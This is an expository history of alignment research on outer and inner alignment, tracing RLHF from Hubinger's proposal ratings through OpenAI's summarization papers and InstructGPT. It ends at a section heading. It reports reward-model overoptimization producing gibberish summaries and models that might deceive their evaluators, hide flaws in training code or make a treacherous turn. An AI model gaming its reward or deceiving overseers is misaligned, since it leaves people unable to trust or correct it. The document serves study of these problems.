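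Hubinger complained in the overview that most work on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling had concentrated on outer alignment "at the expense of inner alignment". This complaint does not by itself imply that inner alignment is harder. His ratings of individual proposals were also more cautious than his remarks in the interview. The table gives his verdicts on seven of the proposals.

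| Proposal | What the model is trained to do | Is the objective outer aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Imitate a person who has the model's help | Depends on HCH, with reason for hope |
| Approval-based amplification | Win that person's approval | Hard to guarantee, because models may game the approval |
| Narrow reward modeling | Score well on a reward model in one domain | Very hard to tell |
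| Recursive reward modeling | Score well on a reward model taught with AI help | Very open question |
| Debate | Win arguments before a human judge | Very open question |
| Microscope AI | Predict data, so that people can study what it learned | Probably not |
| STEM AI | Solve science, engineering and mathematics problems | Probably not |

Narrow reward modeling is close to the 2017 method but adds tools for inspecting the networks. Hubinger was unsure whether it was outer aligned, partly because the agent might trick the user into thinking it was doing a good job. He was most hopeful about imitation, which avoids rewarding a model for pleasing its judge. His relative optimism about outer alignment therefore did not come from confidence in rewards learned from human comparisons.

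### Theory first, and not everyone agreed

Hubinger gave the interview two months before OpenAI published its results on summaries and about a year and a half before InstructGPT. The one earlier experiment with a language model was in September 2019, when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, on human preferences.

Hubinger did not mention it or the 2017 experiments in the interview. He cited GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of large models, of training data rich enough to teach a model about its goal, and of how well developers could train models to predict text. He did not cite them as evidence that a learned reward had captured what people want. His comparative claim was theoretical and came before the better-known results with language models.

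Other researchers accepted the worry about inner alignment without comparing it to outer alignment. Richard Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) to assemble the most compelling case that artificial general intelligence might threaten humanity. In the chapter on alignment, from October 2020, he argued that a suitable reward function is not enough, since an agent's motivations may still diverge from what its designers intended. That argument leaves open whether finding a suitable reward function is the easier part, and Ngo also pointed to a problem for outer alignment, which is that good behavior is hard to recognize when goals are complex.

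Not everyone was optimistic about outer alignment. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Hubinger, suggested that people had "absolutely no idea" how to capture human preferences and that this seemed much harder than building powerful optimizers. Perry was comparing outer alignment with making AI more capable, not with inner alignment, so his view didn't directly contradict Hubinger's ranking, but it shows how unsolved the outer problem looked to an informed listener.

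A more direct challenge had come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Yudkowsky could not find a concrete, consistent version of amplification that worked as a whole, and he did not regard the difficulties as minor or technical. He was objecting to the entire proposal, not ranking outer alignment above inner alignment. But if he was right, Hubinger had lost his strongest candidate for solving the outer problem and much of his reason for thinking that less work remained on it than on the inner problem.

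## 2020 and 2021: summaries trained on human comparisons

OpenAI first tried human comparisons on a language model a year before its better-known work on summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In two of them, the model had to continue a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid description in the other. After training on 5,000 human choices, it wrote continuations that judges preferred to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. When the model wrote summaries, the people OpenAI hired to judge them liked ones that the researchers thought poor.

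The other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, went less well even with 60,000 choices. The models became "smart copiers", in the paper's words. They copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, and skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred these copies to human-written summaries in 96 percent of Reddit cases and 84 percent of news cases. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying only the first three sentences.

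Labelers preferred the copied summaries partly because a copied sentence is usually true. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for models that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred the copies to the human-written summaries themselves. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Copying is easy to check for, so a labeler who looks mainly for it can work fast. The reward model had learned to predict the labelers' choices, so their errors made the reward misspecified.

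### Closer work with the labelers

In 2019, labels arrived continuously during training, so a careless labeler's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary.

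New labelers practiced on shared examples, and for some of these the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen and why. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the labelers who did worst. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to say. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

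Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time when comparing summaries from one of the imitation-trained models, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The new models did not turn into copiers. The larger one copied slightly less, measured by shared word pairs, than a model of the same size that had only imitated human-written summaries. Labelers also rated summaries poorly when they repeated a Reddit post's opening sentences, although the 2019 labelers had preferred such summaries to human-written ones 97 percent of the time. Both projects drew their posts from the same collection, so the difference probably came mostly from how the researchers had trained the labelers. The researchers had also made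 their own opinion the standard in advance, by defining the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

News articles complicate this account, because the 2020 labelers again preferred an article's opening sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers examined the 20 strongest of these preferences in a sample of 143 comparisons and found them reasonable. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten added facts not in the article. The 2019 labelers' preference for copied news sentences may therefore have been partly justified.

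In 2017, Christiano and colleagues credited continuing feedback with stopping agents from exploiting the reward model. When labels are collected in batches, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so something else has to keep the policy to outputs whose scores can be trusted.

### The reward and its KL penalty

The reward model reads a post x and a summary y and gives the summary a score r(x, y). Its training minimizes this loss:

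loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))]

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry formula did in 2017. The researchers then shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores 2.0 has a predicted 88 percent chance of being preferred to one that scores zero.

The policy does not train on this score alone. Its full reward is:

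R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward for moving away from the model it started as. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained would write summary y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, which had learned to imitate Reddit users' own summaries, would write it. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs.

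Suppose one summary scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 10, which means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the net reward is 1.5. A second summary scores only 1.8 but has a log-ratio of 2, so its penalty is 0.1 and its net reward is higher, at 1.7. If β falls to 0.01, the net rewards become 1.90 and 1.78, and the first summary has the higher one. A lower β therefore means stronger optimization of the learned score.

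The penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring varied outputs and discourages summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on. It does not supply a goal. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, a bug reversed the reward. The penalty still kept the text natural, but the model learned to write sexually explicit text in response to any opening, because labelers had been told to rate such text very low. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

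Hubinger's definition of outer alignment asks what would maximize an objective, and for a penalized reward there is a formula. The 2019 paper gives it for a known reward, and in the notation used here it reads:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.05, each extra point of score multiplies a summary's probability by exp(20), or about 485 million, so a perfect optimizer would move very far toward whatever the reward model scored highest, despite the penalty. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that their training stopped well short of this optimum, and the same was probably true in 2020. Good summaries from the trained policy are therefore weak evidence about the policy that would maximize the objective.

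### Results on Reddit posts and news

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate the reference summaries, and about 70 percent for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback.

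Length accounts for some of this, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the allowed limit. Correcting for length lowered the feedback models' figures by about five points, but the larger model was still at about 65 percent. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

The models also summarized news well, although all the human comparisons used in training concerned Reddit posts. On a seven-point scale, the larger feedback model's news summaries averaged 5.25, against 4.41 for its imitation-trained counterpart and 5.54 for the human-written references, which were nearly twice as long. The reward model agreed with labelers on news 66.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned something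 about summaries in general.

The experiment took far more labor and computing than the 2017 one. Labeling took thousands of hours, compared with about five for an Atari game, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. The claim that the method was feasible still held for a well-funded laboratory. The researchers did not have the resources to spend the same labeling time on writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, so the results do not settle whether collecting comparisons was the best use of the budget.

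### What happened when the policy optimized harder

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version, with different weights on the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Lowering the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the average log-ratio from 3.8 to 19. The most extreme policy from which they published samples reached 250.

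Light optimization against the reward model made the summaries better. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further gains, but people's preference for the summaries fell behind the predictions and then declined. This pattern, called overoptimization, eventually left the scores anti-correlated with people's choices. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

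A 28-year-old man asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized summary of his post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and goes on to include profanity and pleas for help. Summaries of other posts use nearly the same wording. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and several end in "pls halp". "Learning to summarize from human feedback" notes that such summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The policy seems to have found a few phrases that the reward model overvalued and repeated them across posts.

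Hand-written measures fail in the same way. ROUGE, a standard measure, scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a reference summary. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model's score. The learned reward was the better objective, but raising its score also stopped improving the summaries beyond some point.

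The researchers also examined how the reward model improves with scale, training models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, when trained on all the data, approached the accuracy of a single person.

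The reward model was also sensitive to details that matter. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, it scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. It was less reliable when people improved a summary by shortening it. It gave the improved version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred that version about 76 percent of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter version also usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. It may have learned this because most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people often do ask for advice.

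### A good reward within limits

These results support the adequacy claim. The two main policies had average log-ratios of 18 and 14, and people clearly preferred their summaries at that level of optimization. The reward model's agreement with people on news, and its sensitivity to who did what, suggest that the result did not depend on one dataset.

The claim that human feedback solves outer alignment needs much more evidence, because it concerns optimizers more capable than their evaluators. The optimizer in this experiment was a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that could not match a careful human summarizer, yet it still found outputs that scored highly and read terribly. The cause was a flawed reward rather than a hidden goal, since the policy was doing what its reward encouraged. A more capable optimizer would have more ways to find such outputs.

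The result is weaker evidence against human feedback collected throughout training. The gymnastics summary is obviously bad to a reader, so new comparisons could correct the reward model, as they did in Pong. A larger reward model might also stay accurate under more optimization, an effect that researchers later measured in detail.

### How the authors described their work

Stiennon and colleagues described a "misalignment" between the usual training objective, which is to imitate human text, and what people want, which is good text. This is essentially the outer alignment problem, though they did not use the term. They wrote that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems whose aims differ from what people want. A summary with invented facts is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous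 mistakes.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" called its techniques "promising steps" toward reducing the risks of misaligned AI. It expressed particular interest in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help with the judging, as Christiano had proposed in 2018. OpenAI's announcement added that the technique can optimize for a well-defined notion of good behavior but is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". Neither the paper nor the announcement claimed a solution or compared the difficulty of outer and inner alignment.

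### Readers in 2020 and 2021

Shah posted a draft of his Alignment Newsletter entry in the forum thread *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. He called the paper "a great look at what reward learning would look like at scale". His two main lessons were that data quality becomes very important and that having very large models does not mean one can optimize the reward arbitrarily. He also pointed out that the reference summaries varied in quality, so beating them did not make the model superhuman.

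Another commenter objected that, as far as anyone could tell, the same labelers had supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries. A model tuned to certain people's taste will please those people more than a model that was not. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in their own work. The objection is somewhat weaker because researchers agreed with labelers on 73 percent of the final judgments, so the labelers were not just rewarding their own quirks. But the researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them, and the paper did not report how people outside the project would have judged the main results.

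Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), treated the summarization paper as a partial first example of research she wanted much more of. Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that GPT-3 seemed to know enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet tended to imitate those strangers. She wanted researchers to practice getting such knowledge out of models that know more than their supervisors.

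Cotra proposed "sandwiching" as the next step. Researchers would pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They would then look for ways to help the less capable group give training feedback as good as the experts'. For medical advice, laypeople would train the model without help from doctors, who would check the advice afterward. The 2020 summaries had beaten the human demonstrations, but the judges could still tell good summaries from bad ones. In the comments, she said that no published work had yet trained a model to outperform its evaluators' judgments.

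Cotra thought the scariest single source of risk was an inner alignment problem, a "treacherous turn" by a deceptively aligned model, and she conceded that her proposal did not directly address it. But she held that a significant share of the total risk still came from "mundane" outer alignment failures, and she thought research on them deserved more people and money.

Her commenters disagreed about how much the existing work had achieved. One wrote that research of this type, including the summarization paper, was already "a standard way to make progress on the full alignment problem". This was among the more favorable readings from these two years, and even this commenter claimed only progress. Another argued that, even setting aside inner alignment, the most likely failure was a system that looked good to its supervisors without being good. This commenter compared the problem to a business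 owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, the owner can't judge the legal text, and centuries of practice have not produced a good solution.

Christiano, who had led the summarization team and had since left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, discussed the problem in December 2021 with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. While explaining how he chose research problems, he described outer alignment as "an easy, special case to start with", which out of context sounds like the comparative claim. He found it useful to assume that no single decision could be catastrophic, so that developers could keep retraining a system as it made mistakes, and to look for a good reward under that assumption. He immediately added that outer alignment was not technically a special case, and he doubted that the eventual techniques would divide neatly into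 outer and inner ones.

He did not think human feedback had finished even this easier part. He called it "the most basic thing you can do" and valued it for making plain its main assumption, that a person can tell which of two behaviors is better. He expected the remaining problems to become easier as AI improved where that assumption holds, but he was more worried about cases where it fails. If an AI system drafts two infrastructure bills, for example, hardly anyone can say which would serve the country better, and he knew of no really credible proposal for inferring the answer from what people say and do.

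Christiano suggested that one could train a system to predict videos of the future and let people choose the future they like best. But the system might build a pleasant village in front of the camera while everything outside the frame went wrong. The simulated hand had misled its evaluators in a similar way in 2017. In 2021, Christiano was spending most of his time on this kind of failure.

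## 2022: InstructGPT and OpenAI's account of it as alignment progress

InstructGPT was the first product in which OpenAI used its alignment research. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published on January 27, announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's language models. In March, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described in full how OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on human judgments at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

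The 2020 models had a single task, which the researchers could explain to labelers in advance. An API customer might ask InstructGPT for a story about a bear, a list of science fiction books or a reply to an email. The model had to infer from each request what the person wanted, and one learned reward had to cover all these tasks.

### Training on customers' requests

Most of the prompts came from customers who had used an earlier version of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground. That version had been trained only on human-written demonstrations. OpenAI notified these customers that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues filtered out personal information, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Nearly half the prompts were requests to generate text, and only 4 percent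 were requests for a summary.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text. The training used three sets of prompts:

- *Demonstrations.* Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors had also written most of these prompts themselves. Only 1,430 came from customers, who had rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.
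- *Rankings.* For about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The reward model learned from these rankings.
- *Practice prompts.* The policy then answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. Nobody labeled this set.

Contractors produce more comparisons by ranking several outputs than by judging one pair at a time. Ranking four outputs yields 6 comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model's loss was otherwise the same as in 2020, and so was the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.02.

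A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three policies, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a larger reward model could be unstable, and in their early experiments the smaller one had produced equally strong policies.

The first models trained this way got worse at some things GPT-3 had done well, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The full objective became:

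E[R(x, y)] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

R(x, y) is the penalized reward from 2020, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. In the second part, z is a passage from the original training text, and the policy is rewarded for giving that passage a high probability. With the weight γ at 27.8, the policy has to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learns to score highly on the reward model. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost abilities in tests on the smallest model, even at 100 times the usual strength.

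### What improved and what did not

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. Some of this gap came from GPT-3 not treating the requests as instructions, so the researchers also tested it with an introduction containing worked examples before each request. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best introduction. With it, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71 percent.

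Neither figure isolates the effect of the learned reward, because InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations. A better comparison is with a model of the same size fine-tuned only on those demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73 percent of the time, which suggests that the reward model and reinforcement learning added a good deal.

InstructGPT also made up facts less often. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summaries, it invented something 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results, which rely on human ratings, they called the improvement small though significant.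 They thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the test's automatic scoring had overstated the gains.

The results on offensive text depended on the instructions. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, and about as many when given no particular instruction. When instructed to use maximally biased and offensive language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. At the largest model size, its average score from an automatic toxicity rater was 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

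Readers of the 2020 paper had worried that a model trained on certain people's choices would naturally please those people. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72 percent of the time and those of other labelers 70 percent. Labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

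### Faults that came from the reward

Ouyang and colleagues published some of the model's mistakes. One prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very likely explode, but InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors. GPT-3 had answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Labelers may then have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, the policy hedged because its reward was slightly wrong and encouraged hedging.

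A second fault was that the researchers deliberately trained the model on a reward that differed from their own standard. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as the researchers wrote, "this is what we really care about". The researchers had put off teaching the model to refuse requests because this raised hard design questions, such as how to stop it from refusing harmless ones. As a result, when asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested disguising the goods and bribing an employee.

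Ouyang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty but did not repeat the 2020 experiment in which heavy optimization turned summaries into gibberish. Labelers rated the answers poorly when there was no penalty, and the best results came with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02. The learned reward was useful, but apparently still not safe to maximize without a constraint on the policy.

### Four lessons for alignment research

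In a section headed "Implications for alignment research", Ouyang and colleagues explained why they thought the work mattered beyond OpenAI's product. They were improving the alignment of existing systems because this gave them clear feedback on which methods worked. They acknowledged as a disadvantage that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They then drew four lessons.

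The first lesson was that alignment took far fewer resources than building the model. Training the largest InstructGPT by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Since labelers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, the researchers argued that, for the kinds of language tasks their customers had, more spending on alignment would help more than larger models would. The computing figure leaves out human labor, which OpenAI later put at about 20,000 hours, vastly more than in 2017 but still an amount OpenAI could afford.

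OpenAI's researchers also saw some evidence that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general. More than 96 percent of the training data was in English and little of it involved code, yet the model could often answer questions about programs and follow requests in other languages. Such generalization would matter a great deal for outer alignment, because people cannot supervise every task. But the evidence was a set of examples picked to illustrate the behavior, and the researchers did not measure how often it occurred. One Swedish prompt asked for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English, occasionally using the Swedish word "groda" for the frog. Following instructions in Swedish also does not show that the reward would stay accurate on work that people cannot judge.

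The third lesson was that the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when it is aligned, was low. Developers might refuse to use a safer method if it made their models less capable, so the researchers counted their success in limiting the loss as good news for RLHF. The loss was small on many tests, but not zero. On SQuAD, a reading test, the largest GPT-3 scored 64 without worked examples. Reinforcement learning alone reduced this to 44, and mixing in the original training text brought it back to 60. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 28, 13 and 15, so most of the loss remained. When the model was given worked examples, the DROP scores were 35, 28 and 33, and mixing recovered most of the loss.

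Ouyang and colleagues wrote, as their last lesson, that they had validated alignment techniques in the real world, where earlier research had relied on theory, toy problems and public datasets. Their customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, while two large public collections of instructions consisted mostly of tasks that a computer can grade. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on those collections, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time.

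This validation was less direct than it sounds. Customers wrote the prompts, but paid labelers judged the answers without knowing how customers meant to use them. The customer prompts all came from the Playground, not from finished products. OpenAI had also disclosed in a footnote to its January announcement that the models it was selling used "a similar but slightly different training method".

According to the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later disclosed that text-davinci-002, one of its instruction-following models, had been trained to imitate human demonstrations and outputs that labelers had given the top score. It had not been trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model, though the later text-davinci-003 had. A participant in the forum discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* dated the disclosure to October 2022 and argued that readers had been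 misled for ten months. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that readers could easily take the model for InstructGPT unless they read very carefully.

This matters for outer alignment because a model that imitates highly rated answers is never trained to seek out whatever a reward model overvalues. Its success with customers is therefore weak evidence of whether a learned reward stays reliable when a model is optimized against it. The paper's own comparisons are better evidence because they included models trained by reinforcement learning.

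### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the result by choosing what to ask. OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

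These groups can want different things. A customer may want a chatbot that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which isn't necessarily good for those people. In most cases only one contractor ranked the answers to a prompt, so disagreements between contractors often went unnoticed. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it was impossible to train one system that matched everyone's preferences.

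OpenAI also said that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes wrote sexual or violent text that nobody had requested. OpenAI thought that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked even when this could cause harm, and better instruction-following had made misuse easier.

### OpenAI's posts in January and August

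The January announcement contained most of the same results and caveats. OpenAI wrote that its techniques were effective at "significantly improving the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions", but also that the models were far from fully aligned. It suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used too little computing to teach the model much that was new. In the comparison with a GPT-3 model 100 times larger, the small InstructGPT still lacked the larger model's knowledge, but it used what it had in the way customers wanted, while GPT-3 continued prompts as if they were text from a web page. The result therefore shows how poorly next-word prediction matched customers' wishes, as well as how well the new reward did.

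In August, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out a longer-term plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people evaluate other systems, and finally train systems to do alignment research. The authors took InstructGPT's low cost as a sign that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit". They reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the untuned models, but that some found it much less creative, which public tests had not revealed.

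OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The method assumes that people can evaluate what a system does. This was easy for most API tasks, but future models might learn to give evaluators the answers they want to hear. OpenAI hoped to get around this with AI assistance, and some early evidence suggested this could work. In a summarization task, people found 50 percent more flaws in a model's answers when they were shown the model's own criticisms of them.

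The post's boldest claim is that, even without fundamentally new ideas, OpenAI could probably build systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially. People would then mostly check research instead of producing it. OpenAI admitted that this might fail if the least capable system that could help was already too dangerous to use, and that the lessons of InstructGPT might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* keeps some of that caution, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

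The day after OpenAI published its plan, Hilton (2022), a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, drew a related distinction in a forum post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Hilton separated "practical alignment", making deployed models as aligned as possible, from "scalable alignment", which concerns models beyond human supervision. OpenAI had teams for both, and they worked closely together. Good results in practical alignment could thus be encouraging without showing that scalable alignment would work.

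### Leike's reasons for optimism

In December 2022, Jan Leike, who had led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe, gave the most optimistic reading of the three experiments in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He recalled thinking in 2017 that learning from human preferences was reasonably likely not to really work, but it worked even on Atari games. He called the 2020 summaries the first convincing demonstration that RLHF worked on language models and could handle goals that are fuzzy, as human values are. He made these judgments in hindsight, and they go further than the claims made in the 2017 and 2020 papers.

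InstructGPT impressed Leike most. It revealed an "alignment overhang", meaning that language models could already behave much better than they did and needed only modest training to do so. Leike would have been amazed if human feedback had improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in size, and it seemed to match a hundredfold increase. Leike counted about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 answers the model gave during training, few enough that people could have judged every answer by hand. The 50,000 figure seems to count rankings, including those set aside for testing. Counting pairs instead gives about ten times as many comparisons, but people could still have judged all 300,000 answers by hand.

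The essay gave five reasons for optimism. These results were part of the first, along with the extensive knowledge of human values that language models start with. A few years earlier, the most likely path to AGI had seemed to be game-playing agents with no such knowledge. The second reason was that OpenAI needed only a system good enough to help with alignment research, which could be narrow, closely watched and cut off from the internet. The other three were that evaluating work is easier than producing it, that researchers could improve their methods step by step against a measurable target, and that language models would become capable enough to help.

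The claim about evaluation is important because OpenAI's plan relied on people checking work they could not have done themselves. Leike's examples included sports, smartphones and scientific papers. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, might take 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5 percent of the time. Leike granted that work designed to deceive its reviewers might be much harder to check. For example, a malicious system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling only the random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know of this trick would miss it.

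Leike also warned that an AI system might predict how a drug affects the body without being able to explain why, so that even people with AI help could not tell whether the drug was safe. OpenAI had looked for signs of such hidden knowledge by testing whether models could detect flaws in their answers that they did not mention when asked for criticism. The gap between the flaws they detected and those they mentioned was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew, which worried Leike. Leike also expected models to learn at some point to fool their human evaluators, and cautioned that researchers who succeed in easier cases might still fail in harder ones.

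### What each document claimed about outer alignment

The InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's two posts all concern outer alignment, but none of them uses the term. Ouyang and colleagues called next-word prediction a "misaligned" objective, and in August OpenAI described its goal as a training signal "aligned with human intent". Leike did use the term, with "outer" in quotation marks, and called it the main focus of the research. The table sorts the four documents by the claims they make.

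| Document | Feasibility | Adequacy | Comparative | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January announcement | Yes | Partly, with known failures | No | No |
| InstructGPT paper | Yes | Yes, for the labelers' preferences on customers' prompts | No | No |
| August post | Yes | Yes, for tasks that people can judge | Left open | Denied for human feedback alone |
| Leike's essay | Yes | Yes, for current models | Attributed to other researchers | No |

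In August OpenAI said that one limit of its plan was that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. That is consistent with outer alignment being the easier problem, but does not assert it. In December Leike wrote that some researchers think outer alignment is not the most difficult part, and then argued that inner alignment might need no separate solution.

Leike had made the argument in more detail earlier that year in *What is inner alignment?* (2022). Its example is an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a yellow gem in a maze. When the researchers offered the agent a yellow star and a red gem, it went for the star. Leike pointed out that with a trustworthy reward for the new situation, developers could notice the mistake and retrain the agent. Inner alignment would then reduce to problems that developers already have to solve for outer alignment: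 evaluating behavior reliably, detecting when circumstances have changed, and avoiding disasters in the meantime.

If this is right, outer alignment is hardly the easier half, because most of the inner problem depends on it. The reward would have to be accurate in the unfamiliar situations where learned rewards had done worst. Leike acknowledged this difficulty, pointing to Atari agents that exploited a reward model nobody had updated. The argument also assumes that people will notice a wrong goal while they can still correct it, which a deceptively aligned system would try to prevent.

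## Late 2022 and early 2023: the dispute over whether human feedback solved outer alignment

On November 4, 2022, a user named Charbel-Raphaël posted a question on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish informal work: "Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?" Charbel-Raphaël was due to give a talk on human feedback the next day and couldn't understand why the method divided people so much. Over the next three months, the argument spread to several other posts, including one by Christiano.

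### "80% of the problems"

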